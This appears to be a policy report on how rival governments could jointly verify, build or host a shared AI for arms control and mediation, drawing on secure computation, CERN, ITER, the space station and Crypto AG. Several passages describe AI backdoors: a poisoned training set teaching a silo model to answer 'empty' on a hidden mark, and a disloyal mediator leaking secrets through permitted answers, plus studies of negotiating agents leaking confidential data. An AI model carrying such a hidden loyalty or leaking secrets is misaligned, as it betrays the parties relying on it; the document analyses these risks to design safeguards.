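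Some designs split each side's secrets between outside computers. One in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) divides each negotiator's preferences between two mediators, which must not communicate because together they could recover everything. Two companies running the mediators might be tempted to combine their pieces. If Washington and Beijing each ran one, neither could do so without giving up its own secrets, so their hostility would help keep the pieces separate.

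Satellite operators have a practical use for secure computation. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one and produced more than 1,800 pieces of debris at least 10 centimetres across. Operators could avoid collisions more easily if they shared exact orbits, but Suh, Hibbard and colleagues explain in *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (2025) that an enemy could use the same data to attack a satellite.

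*High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which two satellite operators enter their private orbital data and learn only the probability of a collision. The calculation takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. The Estonian company Cybernetica developed a similar system, described in *Estimate satellite collision probability on encrypted trajectories*, under a programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. Cybernetica presents it as a way to build trust between states. Both projects showed that the method works, but not that rival militaries would rely on it.

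Many such systems are designed for parties that are "honest but curious", which follow the procedure but try to learn whatever they can from it. Hemenway and colleagues also describe how to enforce the procedure on a party that tries to cheat. However, the cryptography cannot verify that an operator has entered a satellite's real path. A state could enter invented paths and use the answers to search for a secret satellite, so the operators would have to limit the number of questions, as the river states would.

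### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a host claims to have coloured a map in three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, but wants to keep the colouring secret. The host swaps the colours at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and covers every country. The inspector picks one border, and the host uncovers the countries on either side. The inspector sees two different colours but learns nothing about the original colouring, because the host swaps the colours again before each round. If the map has 20 borders and the colouring is wrong somewhere, each round has at least a 5% chance of exposing the fault. A cheating host would have less than a 1 in 28,000 chance of passing 200 rounds.

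Physicists have applied this idea to the problem behind the Trilateral Initiative's detector, confirming that a warhead is real without revealing its design. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that compares the warhead with one the inspector already trusts, such as one from a missile the inspector chose. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and makes bubbles in a row of detectors. The pattern of bubbles would reveal the design, so the host secretly puts bubbles in the detectors beforehand.

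For example, if a real warhead would add 700 bubbles to one detector, the host starts that detector at 500. The total is then about 1,200, the same as a detector that started at zero would show with nothing in the beam. If every detector ends up near 1,200, the inspector learns only that the two objects match. A fake that let more neutrons through might add 850 bubbles and bring the total to 1,350. That is 150 too many, well beyond the random variation of about 35.

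A dishonest host could prepare detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with the trusted warhead and which with the other one. A host with one set prepared for the fake has a 50% chance of a lucky match in a single test. The chance of getting through ten tests is about 1 in 1,000, if the tests reliably catch mismatches. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because the method hides the design only if the host prepares the detectors correctly.

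Philippe and colleagues tested this on steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. Rearranging, adding or removing cubes was easy to detect, but replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one gave a weaker signal. A fake could also have the right shape but the wrong kind of plutonium. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an experiment with neutrons that can tell such materials apart. The host hides the object's exact contents by adding a filter of undisclosed thickness, so inspectors can work out only the combined mass of the object and the filter.

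An AI could compare a suspect warhead with a trusted one while their readings stay encrypted. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023) tested this on simulated readings, using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A small neural network was right 100% of the time on unencrypted data and 93.4% of the time on encrypted data. The encrypted version required cutting the readings from 900 points and eight detectors to one point and one detector. The scheme also needs an independent authority to own the network and supervise the inspection.

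### What encryption costs for a language model

Language models are far larger than that network. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running such models under cryptography. The largest model with full protection had 13 billion weights, a limit that has not moved since 2024, while the largest ordinary models have passed a trillion. A model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Das and colleagues collected published times per token and projected them to larger models:

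| System | Who must take part | 7–13 billion weights | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a trusted supplier of keys | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | Three parties that do not collude | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, one question at a time | Two parties | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

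Without encryption, a model with 70 billion weights produces a token in tens of milliseconds. SIGMA's times also exclude the keys, which for a model that size would fill about 1.4 terabytes and take about 20 minutes to deliver over a fast local network.

The two faster systems need outsiders whom both sides trust, which rival states lack. Most systems also assume that everyone follows the procedure, and protecting against active cheating requires considerably more computing resources. A 500-word draft from the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 21 hours with SIGMA, not counting the keys, and more than three months with NEXUS, so both are too slow for a mediator that holds a conversation.

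Encryption is more practical for the silo question, because the answer is a single word and the governments can wait a few hours for it. A small specialist model might be enough. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports running BERT-large, an older language model with about 340 million weights, in 3 seconds, with 37 gigabytes of keys per run. If a similarly small model could analyze silo images well, two governments could probably run it under encryption.

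### A model as the trusted third party

For bigger or vaguer questions, Shumailov and colleagues would replace the cryptography with a capable model that has restricted inputs and outputs and no memory. Suppose two navies want to know whether their planned exercises risk an accidental clash. Nobody can write a formula for that, so secure computation won't work. A language model could read both plans, answer only "yes" or "no", and keep no record of them.

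Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a chip, X-raying the chip to compare it with its blueprints, and putting it in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. Cutting the power would clear the chip's memory. But 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish between about a million possibilities, so the navies would still need to limit their questions.

The proposal relies on the model behaving well, which Shumailov and colleagues accept is a weaker guarantee than the hard mathematical problems behind cryptography. They also accept that current technology meets their requirements only in part. The proposal assumes that the model has no hidden loyalty and that everyone trusts the host, and both assumptions would fail between hostile states. A disloyal model could leak a secret even through a permitted answer, for example by answering "yes" whenever the rival's plan included a submarine.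 Full attestation would also require published weights, which each side could use to practise fooling the model.

The prototype by Duddu and He shows why restricting the output matters. They gave three small open-weight models documents containing secrets and tested the models with hostile questions. The undefended models revealed secrets, in exact words or paraphrase, in 59% to 100% of cases. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. Leaks fell to between 1% and 3%. Answers that took 2 or 3 seconds to produce took about 9 seconds to check, and rewriting took another 29.

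Those figures cover only secrets that a standard tool could recognise, such as names, places and dates. A government's bargaining strategy would be harder to recognise, so a checker might let it through.

Protected hardware can still leak information about the data inside through the time a chip takes, the power it uses and the signals it gives off. Duddu and He reduce two such leaks. Their model always generates the same number of tokens, however short the answer, and it reads every record in a database in a fixed order, so an observer cannot see which ones mattered. They do not cover attacks on the hardware itself, which a rival government might well try.

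### Whether language models keep confidences

A mediator that drafts proposals has to say more than "yes" or "no", so it matters whether the model can do this without revealing either side's secrets. *MAGPIE* (2025) measured how much private information AI agents leaked while negotiating with one another. GPT-5 leaked the least, but still leaked 35.1%. When the researchers told it exactly what to protect and what the penalty would be, it leaked 25.0%. The same instructions reduced leaks by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

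Newer models still have this problem. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) adds that a refusal can itself reveal a secret. When an attacker asked models to repeat a list of short strings, some left out only the string that matched part of their secret code and said it overlapped with confidential information. DeepSeek's model refused without giving a reason when the list contained part of the code. To avoid giving secrets away like this, a mediator would have to refuse all of Beijing's questions about Washington's limits in the same way, including those with harmless answers.

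An agent can also reveal a secret by following its instructions. In one of Li and Shi's tests, an agent selling a car for $15,000 had to hide its minimum of $12,000 and end the conversation if the buyer offered less than $11,500. A buyer who could restart the conversation would find the $11,500 cutoff by noticing which offers ended it.

Training helps AI models keep secrets. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes models trained to protect the secrets of the people they represent. In the failures it analyses, the agent made a legitimate request but supported it with a fact nobody had asked for. This suggests a mediator should say as little as its task allows, although one that never explains its proposals may persuade nobody.

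Most of these tests probably understate the danger. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), another test of bargaining agents, does not count secrets that leak through paraphrases or patterns of concessions. It also notes that today's AI negotiators often fail to exploit the other side's limit after discovering it, and government analysts would exploit it more often. The agents in the car and *Loyal Agents* tests had to protect only one side's secrets, while a mediator has to protect both sides' secrets and use them to write its proposals.

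Two governments could test how well an AI mediator keeps secrets before trusting it with real ones. They could give copies of it invented negotiating limits, then have each side's analysts question it, study its proposals, and try to guess the other side's limits. This would test both whether the mediator reveals the limits when questioned and whether the rule it uses to make proposals gives them away. The result would hold only for the number of questions the analysts had asked, so the governments would have to cap questions at that number in real talks.

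## Building the system together: lessons from CERN, ITER and the International Space Station

Even if an AI mediator keeps every secret in tests, one government will usually be relying on a system that the other's companies built. Building the system together is meant to solve this problem. If American and Chinese engineers chose the data, wrote the code and ran the training side by side, each government would hear about every step from its own engineers and wouldn't have to trust a product the other had built.

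Rivals have built complicated machines together before. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) writes that the idea of a "CERN for AI" draws on three such projects: the CERN physics laboratory, the ITER fusion reactor and the International Space Station.

### CERN and the Soviet laboratories

CERN began as a project of one side in the Cold War. Twelve European states founded it near Geneva in 1954, and its *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. In 1956 the Soviet Union set up its own international laboratory, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), in Dubna with ten other socialist countries, including China. In *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva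 Neto quote Soviet records that give the reasons. A deputy minister, Boris Vannikov, warned that paying for CERN's facilities would not guarantee access to them in the event of "possible complications". China could raise the same objection to relying on an AI system housed in an American data centre.

CERN and the laboratory at Dubna began exchanging staff in 1960, when three Dubna physicists came to CERN for six months. By 1967, Soviet physicists at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, were finishing the world's most powerful accelerator but wanted better instruments. In a bigger deal that year, CERN agreed to supply equipment to extract the beam and separate its particles, and in return its physicists got to use the accelerator. Joint teams built and tested the equipment, and CERN's director argued that Soviet physicists had to come to Geneva to learn how to run it. The first results came from an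 apparatus with parts from both sides, which had never been done before, according to Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969).

Governments held back some of the technology. The United States blocked the export of a laser and similar equipment, so Serpukhov had to find replacements. *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War* describes how British computers for Serpukhov caused a dispute between London and Washington that involved the CIA.

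CERN imposed no scientific sanctions after the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, according to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023). But its member states responded to the invasion of Ukraine by letting the cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked at CERN before the war, and about 90 of them were able to stay by finding posts at other institutes, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). CERN had to replace Russia's contribution of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year to running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment, but it could carry on without Russia.

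When CERN broke with Russia, it kept a separate agreement with JINR, although it allowed no new joint projects. Critics objected that Russia provides nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its staff. CERN also still works with China. In late November 2026 it renewed a memorandum with a consortium of 25 Chinese institutions (孙, 2026, *欧洲核子研究中心与中国机构签约，机制性对话重启*).

### ITER's shared parts and shared delays

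ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, grew out of a proposal that Mikhail Gorbachev made to Ronald Reagan in 1985. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe bears about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. Members contribute mostly finished parts, which each member orders through its own domestic agency, as ITER's *Intellectual property* explains. Several members make the same kinds of parts so that each learns how to make them.

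The members also share what they learn. Article 10 of the ITER Agreement, in the text published by the Russian legal database Garant, requires equal treatment of all members. ITER must publish its scientific results after allowing time to protect any inventions. Members can use one another's ITER inventions freely in publicly funded fusion research but must negotiate terms for commercial use.

Dividing the work this way has been slow and expensive. In 2022 engineers had to plan repairs to cracked cooling pipes and to sections of the reactor vessel whose edges did not match well enough to weld. The original plan was to switch the reactor on in 2016. Under the schedule ITER's managers proposed in 2024, research starts in 2034 and the project costs another €5 billion. No member has a better reactor of this kind at home, so they can wait. A jointly built AI would have to compete with national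 models that improve every few months, and a government might abandon the shared one before it was finished.

Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia has stayed in ITER since 2022 despite European sanctions, and that Brussels still depends on Russian expertise and technology. In December 2026, ITER's deputy head for science, Alain Bécoulet, said the project was impossible without Russia, which supplies more than 9% of its value and some parts that nobody else makes, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). He was speaking at a congress in St Petersburg, where it would have been awkward to play down Russia's role, but Russia did deliver one of the reactor's giant ring magnets a year into the war.

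### From a docking ring to a space station

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. Earlier docking systems had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other. For this mission, engineers from both countries designed a mechanism with which either craft could take the active role. Each half had a ring with three guide plates. The active craft pushed its ring forward, the guides slid the two rings into line, and latches locked them together. The active craft then pulled its ring back until the two craft were sealed together.

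The two sides agreed on the shapes and forces where their spacecraft would join. Each built its own half of the connection, and they tested the halves together on the ground. Neither had to hand over the plans of its spacecraft. The AI equivalent would be a common format for evidence and answers, with each state building its own model to use it. That would help two national systems work together, but neither state would learn what was inside the other's model.

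The space station goes further, because its crews live in modules that other partners built. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed its governing agreement in 1998. Russia built the first module with American money, but in general each partner owns and controls the modules it provides. Partners normally share whatever data the others need to connect the modules and keep the crew safe, but they can restrict the use of detailed designs and software.

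The Russian section of the International Space Station has the main engines for keeping the station in orbit, while the American section supplies much of the electricity and the gyroscopes that hold the station steady. In July 2022 the head of Russia's space agency said that Russia would leave after 2024, but it later agreed to stay until 2028. In September 2022 the two countries began swapping seats on each other's spacecraft, so that each would still have someone aboard the station if one type of craft stopped flying. NASA has since used American cargo ships to raise the station's orbit, which makes the agency less dependent on Russia.

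China is not a partner in the International Space Station, and the Wolf Amendment makes it hard for it to become one. Since 2011 this American law has barred NASA from working with China bilaterally without special clearance. The Aerospace Corporation (2025) points out that the United States had only just finished assembling the station with former adversaries when the ban began. The law has "completely stalled" talks between the two space agencies, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. The Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026) examines how well NASA enforces it. An article from CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban only encouraged China to speed up its own programme. China began assembling its own station in 2021. Its Shenzhou craft and the American Dragon cannot dock with each other because their mechanisms differ,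 and The Space Review notes that any fix would raise worries about technology transfer.

A similar law could stop even a well-designed joint AI project. Including other countries might help. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* tells researchers that the restrictions don't apply to communication with Chinese government bodies when a third country is involved.

Cooperation with Russia seems to have lasted where the partners would have struggled to replace Russia's contribution. CERN could manage without Russian institutes and ended its cooperation with them, whereas ITER and the space station needed Russian hardware. Three cases can't prove this, and Russia's legal position also differed, since it was a full partner in ITER and the station but never a member of CERN. China's exclusion from the station suggests that politicians also have to let a rival in before anyone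 can come to depend on it.

### How an AI differs from these machines

Belfield thinks the comparison fails because CERN, ITER and the space station have few military uses, while the most advanced AI may be a vital strategic asset and is at high risk of theft. Belfield therefore calls a joint American-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". The Serpukhov deal supports part of this argument. Physicists could share results on particles, but computers alarmed Washington even in the 1960s, and a shared AI would need far more powerful ones. However, Belfield is discussing a project to build the most advanced AI possible. A model that only analyzes pictures of missile silos could be much smaller and would have less military value.

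Secrecy is a related difficulty. CERN has to publish its results, but AI companies hide their best training methods even from competitors in their own country. An American company that brought those methods into a joint project would be teaching them to Chinese engineers, and each government would worry that the other was learning more. The project could avoid this by using only published methods, but it would produce a weaker model. That model might be good enough for silos but not for mediating a crisis.

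Unlike a fusion reactor, a model is also easy to copy, so each government could leave an AI project with the complete weights. This would meet Vannikov's objection, because a state that fell out with its partner would still have the last version they had agreed on. But separate copies would also remove the dependence that helped keep the space station partners together. The governments could restore some of that dependence by encrypting the weights and splitting the key, so that the model would start only when both supplied their halves. Either could then shut it down in a crisis.

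Members of the three projects also never had to accept a machine's judgment against their own country. Russia has no reason to fake the mass of a particle, and an air leak in a Russian module endangers Russia's own cosmonauts. But a state could benefit from planting a false report that a missile silo is empty.

Rivals have also developed verification equipment together, which is a closer precedent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to check that underground nuclear explosions stayed within a treaty limit of 150 kilotons. Each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and both ratified the treaty two years later. The two governments were still competing over the weapons themselves, so they did not need to share what they most wanted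 to protect. A joint silo-reading model would be more like this experiment than like a joint attempt to build superintelligence.

### Training a model under two governments

CERN and ITER offer no procedure for training an AI that both sides can vouch for. For the silo model, one might work like this:

1. Both sides submit pictures and agree on the labels. A computer records a fingerprint of every file, so that nobody can swap one later.
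2. Every change to the data, code or settings needs a digital signature from each side. The training computers reject anything with only one.
3. Each side seals a secret random number, and then both reveal them. The sum fixes the starting weights and the order of the pictures, so neither side can choose a convenient order.
4. Each side runs the training on its own machines, and they compare fingerprints of the weights at regular intervals. If these differ, both go back to the last matching copy and look for the cause.
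5. Both sides test the final weights and sign them. Later updates go through the same steps.

Hardware could enforce the second step. Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, giving each a veto. The exact comparison in the fourth step is feasible for small models, as OPEN-1B showed, but it slows training.

Vetoes would delay the project. If each side independently objected to 5% of changes, about 10 in every 100 would stall. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by majority and by votes weighted by funding, but with two equal members these all amount to consensus. A state could also use its veto to limit what the model learns. If Beijing rejected every picture of a dummy missile as unreliable, the model would never learn to recognise one. The governments could limit each side to a fixed number of rejections, or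 let either side add a replacement picture of the same kind.

If the two teams preferred to share one set of computers, they would have to work in the same building. At many secure American sites, staff must be citizens, and some cannot have close friends or family in a hostile state. Chinese engineers would fail those checks. A joint site would therefore have to be somewhere with no other secrets to steal, and the project could not use classified satellite pictures there.

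### Whether anyone could still tamper with it

A state can be present at every step without understanding what it sees. Suppose the two sides agree on a million training pictures, and one side has slipped in 250 that teach the model to answer "empty" whenever a certain mark appears beside a silo. If the other side checked 1,000 pictures at random, it would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 250. It would have to check about 12,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, its analysts would have to notice that something was wrong with an ordinary-looking picture.

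They could inspect all one million if the stakes justified it. A language model for mediation is much harder to check. Apertus, the Swiss model, was trained on 15 trillion fragments of text. At three-quarters of a word per fragment, one person reading full time would need roughly 375,000 years to read them all, so both sides would have to rely on software to search the text.

A difference in skill would make this worse. The Soviet specialists who came to Geneva had to learn from the people who had built the equipment. If Chinese engineers learned the training method from American ones, they might approve a harmful change because they did not know what to look for. The side with less experience would need its own experts who had trained similar models without the other side's help. The United States and China could both supply such experts, but many smaller rivals could not.

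Joint training would still make tampering harder and riskier. A company working alone can build a hidden loyalty into a model without a rival watching, but a saboteur in a joint project would have to get the change past a suspicious team from the other side. If auditors later found a fault, both governments could use the signed record of who proposed each file to trace it to its source. Joint labelling could also reduce national bias, but it would do less to prevent misalignment, since both teams could make the same mistake in good faith.

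### The proposals for an international AI project

The main proposals differ on whether to include rivals. Goldstein and Salib would merge leading American and Chinese laboratories. Belfield would have the United States build advanced AI with Western companies and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, as it did the F-35 fighter. The computers would be in the United States, and Washington would probably make the main decisions. China would stay outside but might receive edited results of safety tests. Belfield argues that this would reassure Beijing more than a purely American project, because Washington could not easily persuade its allies to join a surprise attack in secret. Even so, Beijing would have little reason to regard the system as shared.

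*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium, which researchers have suggested partly to attract states to a treaty. Barnett and Abeyta propose an agreement led jointly by the United States and China, but its purpose is to stop both from building superintelligence.

Researchers have already trained a large language model in a collaboration inspired by CERN. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes this open project, called BigScience. In 2022, volunteers from many countries trained its model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. BigScience showed that a large international group can agree on data and code. But its members had chosen to work together, and no two hostile governments had to approve their work.

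As of late 2026, none of the proposals had led to a project in which the United States and China train a model together. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one possible condition for lifting a future ban on more advanced AI, and says it would take a "perhaps unprecedented" degree of coordination between states. But if the treaty required the project to include China, Beijing could keep the ban in force by refusing to join.

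## Placing the system with a neutral state or international body

Two governments that can't build a model together might still let one of them build it and ask a third party to keep it. This custodian would run the system for both states without choosing the questions or changing the answers. The states could also divide the custodian's powers among several custodians or keep some for themselves.

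| What a custodian could hold | What it could do if a rival controlled it | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Copy them for that rival | Publishing them, so that there is nothing to steal |
| The computers | Swap the model or read the evidence | Rerunning each finding on both states' own machines |
| The right to approve updates | Let in a harmful change or block a repair | Requiring both states' signatures as well |
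| The logs | Reveal one side's questions or delete signs of tampering | Giving both states sealed copies |
| The off switch | Cut off the service in a crisis | Letting each state keep a working copy |

Placing the system with a neutral custodian reduces the risk that the host will tamper with it, but not the risk that the builder has already done so. Suppose Beijing sees a 20% chance that an American company planted a loyalty in the weights, and a separate 12.5% chance that an American host would tamper with the running system. The combined chance that the system is corrupt is 30%. A neutral host with only a 2% chance of tampering would lower that to about 22%, still far above the 10% that Beijing would accept at most in the earlier examples.

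### The Swiss company that the CIA owned

For decades, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG partly because it was Swiss. Drawing on internal histories by the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, Miller (2020) reports in *The intelligence coup of the century* that the two agencies secretly owned the company and rigged its machines so they could break the buyers' codes.

The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had supplied American troops with a portable cipher machine during the Second World War. In 1951, he agreed to sell the best models only to countries the United States approved. At first this only denied other countries good equipment. But the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, later designed the inner workings of an electronic machine that the company released in 1967.

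Such a machine hides a message by adding a stream of apparently random numbers to its letters. The NSA's design could make the stream repeat sooner than it should, so that the same number hides more than one letter. If 7 hides the letters numbered 5 and 9, they become 12 and 16. Subtracting 12 from 16 cancels the 7 and leaves 4, the difference between the original letters. With enough of these differences, code-breakers can work out the text. The rigging sometimes cut the time this took from months to seconds. The company made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else.

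In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid their ownership behind shell companies and shares that did not require owners to register their names. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA, and many employees sold rigged machines without knowing they were rigged. The company sold to more than 120 countries, and in the 1980s roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from its machines.

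The customers included Algeria and the Vatican, the two mediators described earlier. During the Tehran hostage crisis, President Carter often asked the NSA how Iran's leaders were reacting to the latest messages. Bobby Ray Inman, then its director, told Miller that the agency could answer about 85% of the time, because both the Iranians and the Algerians used Crypto machines. Algeria could therefore expose Iran's position to the United States even if it mediated honestly.

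The Germans left in the early 1990s, fearing exposure. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA was the sole owner from June 1994. It kept the operation going until 2018, when it sold the company's assets.

### What a neutral address is worth

GPDel's *Caso Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that Swiss intelligence had reliable information about Crypto AG's foreign owners and weak machines from autumn 1993. The service used that information to read foreign messages itself. Successive defence ministers were never told, and the rest of the government found out only in autumn 2019, as Swissinfo reported.

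Swiss neutrality made the Crypto AG deception easier. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the committee's summary, notes that companies on Swiss soil benefit from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign spies a reason to use them. In 2020, Swiss law still allowed a foreign agency to do this if it worked with Swiss intelligence to spy on other countries. A treaty placing a shared AI in Switzerland would have to forbid such operations explicitly. Even then, a minister could honestly promise that nobody was tampering with the system and be wrong.

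The Crypto AG case is weaker evidence against a custodian that both sides can inspect. Crypto's customers bought closed machines from hidden owners and could not easily compare them with their neighbours' machines. The Swiss authorities could examine what they bought and influence the design, and the committee concluded that Crypto AG never sold them weak equipment. Another Swiss manufacturer did, but the defence ministry found out and fixed the problem. With a shared AI, both governments could confirm that they had identical weights, so nobody could give one of them a worse version. They would still have to check for flaws present in every copy.

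The Soviet Union and China both suspected Crypto AG of having ties to the West, so neither ever bought from it. The deception worked on states that trusted the company because it was based in Switzerland.

### When a neutral service depends on one state

An honest custodian can also give way to pressure. SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative near Brussels, carries payment instructions between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over records from its American data centre, which held a copy of its worldwide traffic. The public learned about this only in 2006. SWIFT then opened a data centre in Switzerland, so that messages between European banks no longer had to be kept in the United States.

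Moving the data did not remove American influence over SWIFT. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and restored its sanctions. The European Union still supported the deal and had forbidden European companies to comply with those sanctions. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway, after the US Treasury warned that SWIFT could face sanctions itself.

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Khan lost access to his email and bank accounts, according to PBS's *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025). His email ran on Microsoft's software. The company's president, Brad Smith, denied that it had stopped serving the court, as Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services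 to ICC* reports, but Khan's email account was disconnected.

The court prepared for more American sanctions. By September 2026 it had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German product, and paid staff months in advance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). But avoiding American suppliers was not enough. CNews's *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provided cloud services and secure email, dropped its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions.

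On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) quotes the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promising to cripple "its ability to operate". For 180 days, the Treasury allowed the activities needed to keep the court running, to give its member countries time to address American objections. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, calls this an ultimatum to the court and its supporters. A separate licence, listed in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), covers telecommunications and enterprise software. The court's suppliers can therefore keep serving it only as long as the Treasury permits.

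The United States never joined the ICC, whereas it would have agreed to a shared AI and its custodian. But it sanctioned the court after rejecting its decisions, and it might also reject a finding that it had broken a missile treaty. China can also put pressure on a small host country. In 2021 it blocked most Lithuanian exports after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name.

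### A host that runs on foreign chips

A neutral state would probably have to buy the machines from one of the rivals. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, including Switzerland and Singapore. It dropped the rule that May, before it took effect, but could introduce another.

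Buying chips from both sides would only partly solve the problem. A Swiss host could check every finding on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips could breach American export controls. The two rival governments would need to write an exemption into their agreement.

A shared AI with a narrow task could depend on suppliers much less than the ICC does. The court needs email, banking and payroll every day. A model that reads pictures of missile silos might need only a few dozen chips, which the host could own, keep offline and back up with spares. Nobody abroad could then switch it off, as a supplier could with a rented cloud service. The host would depend more on suppliers if the system were a mediator that needed frequent updates and much larger computers.

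### Custodians that rivals have accepted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve in Kazakhstan of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fuel one large reactor. A country can buy from it if it can't get fuel elsewhere and meets conditions set in advance. The United States helped to pay for the reserve, and Russia and China agreed to let the fuel cross their territory, which matters because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The reserve has been open since 2019, but no country is known to have needed it, so it hasn't been tested in a dispute.

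The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan requires less trust than an AI would, because a buyer can measure the uranium when it arrives and only has to trust the IAEA to deliver it. The bank also usefully separates powers. Kazakhstan provides the site but the IAEA owns the fuel, so a Kazakh government that changed its mind could not simply keep it.

Switzerland has long served as a protecting power, a state that looks after one country's interests in another when the two have no diplomatic relations. It took on this role for the United States in Iran in 1980. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Washington used the Swiss embassy in Tehran to urge Iran not to escalate. The Swiss delivered the message without having to vouch for it, and Iran could judge whether to believe it.

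A protecting power is a state that represents one country's interests in another. Both countries must consent to the arrangement, and either can end it. In 2022 Switzerland offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia. Russia refused, arguing that Switzerland was no longer neutral because it had joined the European Union's sanctions. A custodian that both the United States and China accept today might likewise lose the consent of one of them by taking a position on Taiwan.

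Multinational staff help, but it matters whether the international body or their own governments employ them. In the 1990s American intelligence eavesdropped on the Iraqi military through the UN weapons inspection mission, which borrowed its inspectors from governments. The mission that replaced it in 1999 hired its own. The IAEA also employs its inspectors directly. It lets each state reject individual inspectors, but Iran used this right in 2023 to bar several of the most experienced ones.

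The fuel bank and a protecting power both have narrow jobs. Neither decides who is right, and a state that loses confidence in either can leave without giving up anything vital. A custodian of a shared AI should probably be similarly limited to keeping the agreed version running, recording its use, and letting others judge the findings. A state that withdrew could keep its copy of the weights, but the custodian would have to return or destroy that state's secret evidence while both sides watched.

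### Candidates for the United States and China

The main candidates have different weaknesses.

| Candidate | Independence | Technical capacity | Acceptance by both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Neutral by tradition, but open to American economic pressure | High | Plausible |
| Singapore | Close ties to both, and lets US forces use its bases | High | Plausible, with doubts in Beijing |
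| The Vatican | No commercial or military stake in AI | Very low | Weak in Beijing |
| A UN body | Both rivals hold vetoes in the Security Council | Would need to hire staff and buy machines | Weak in Washington |
| China's new AI organisation | Based in Shanghai | Could draw on Chinese companies | Very weak in Washington |

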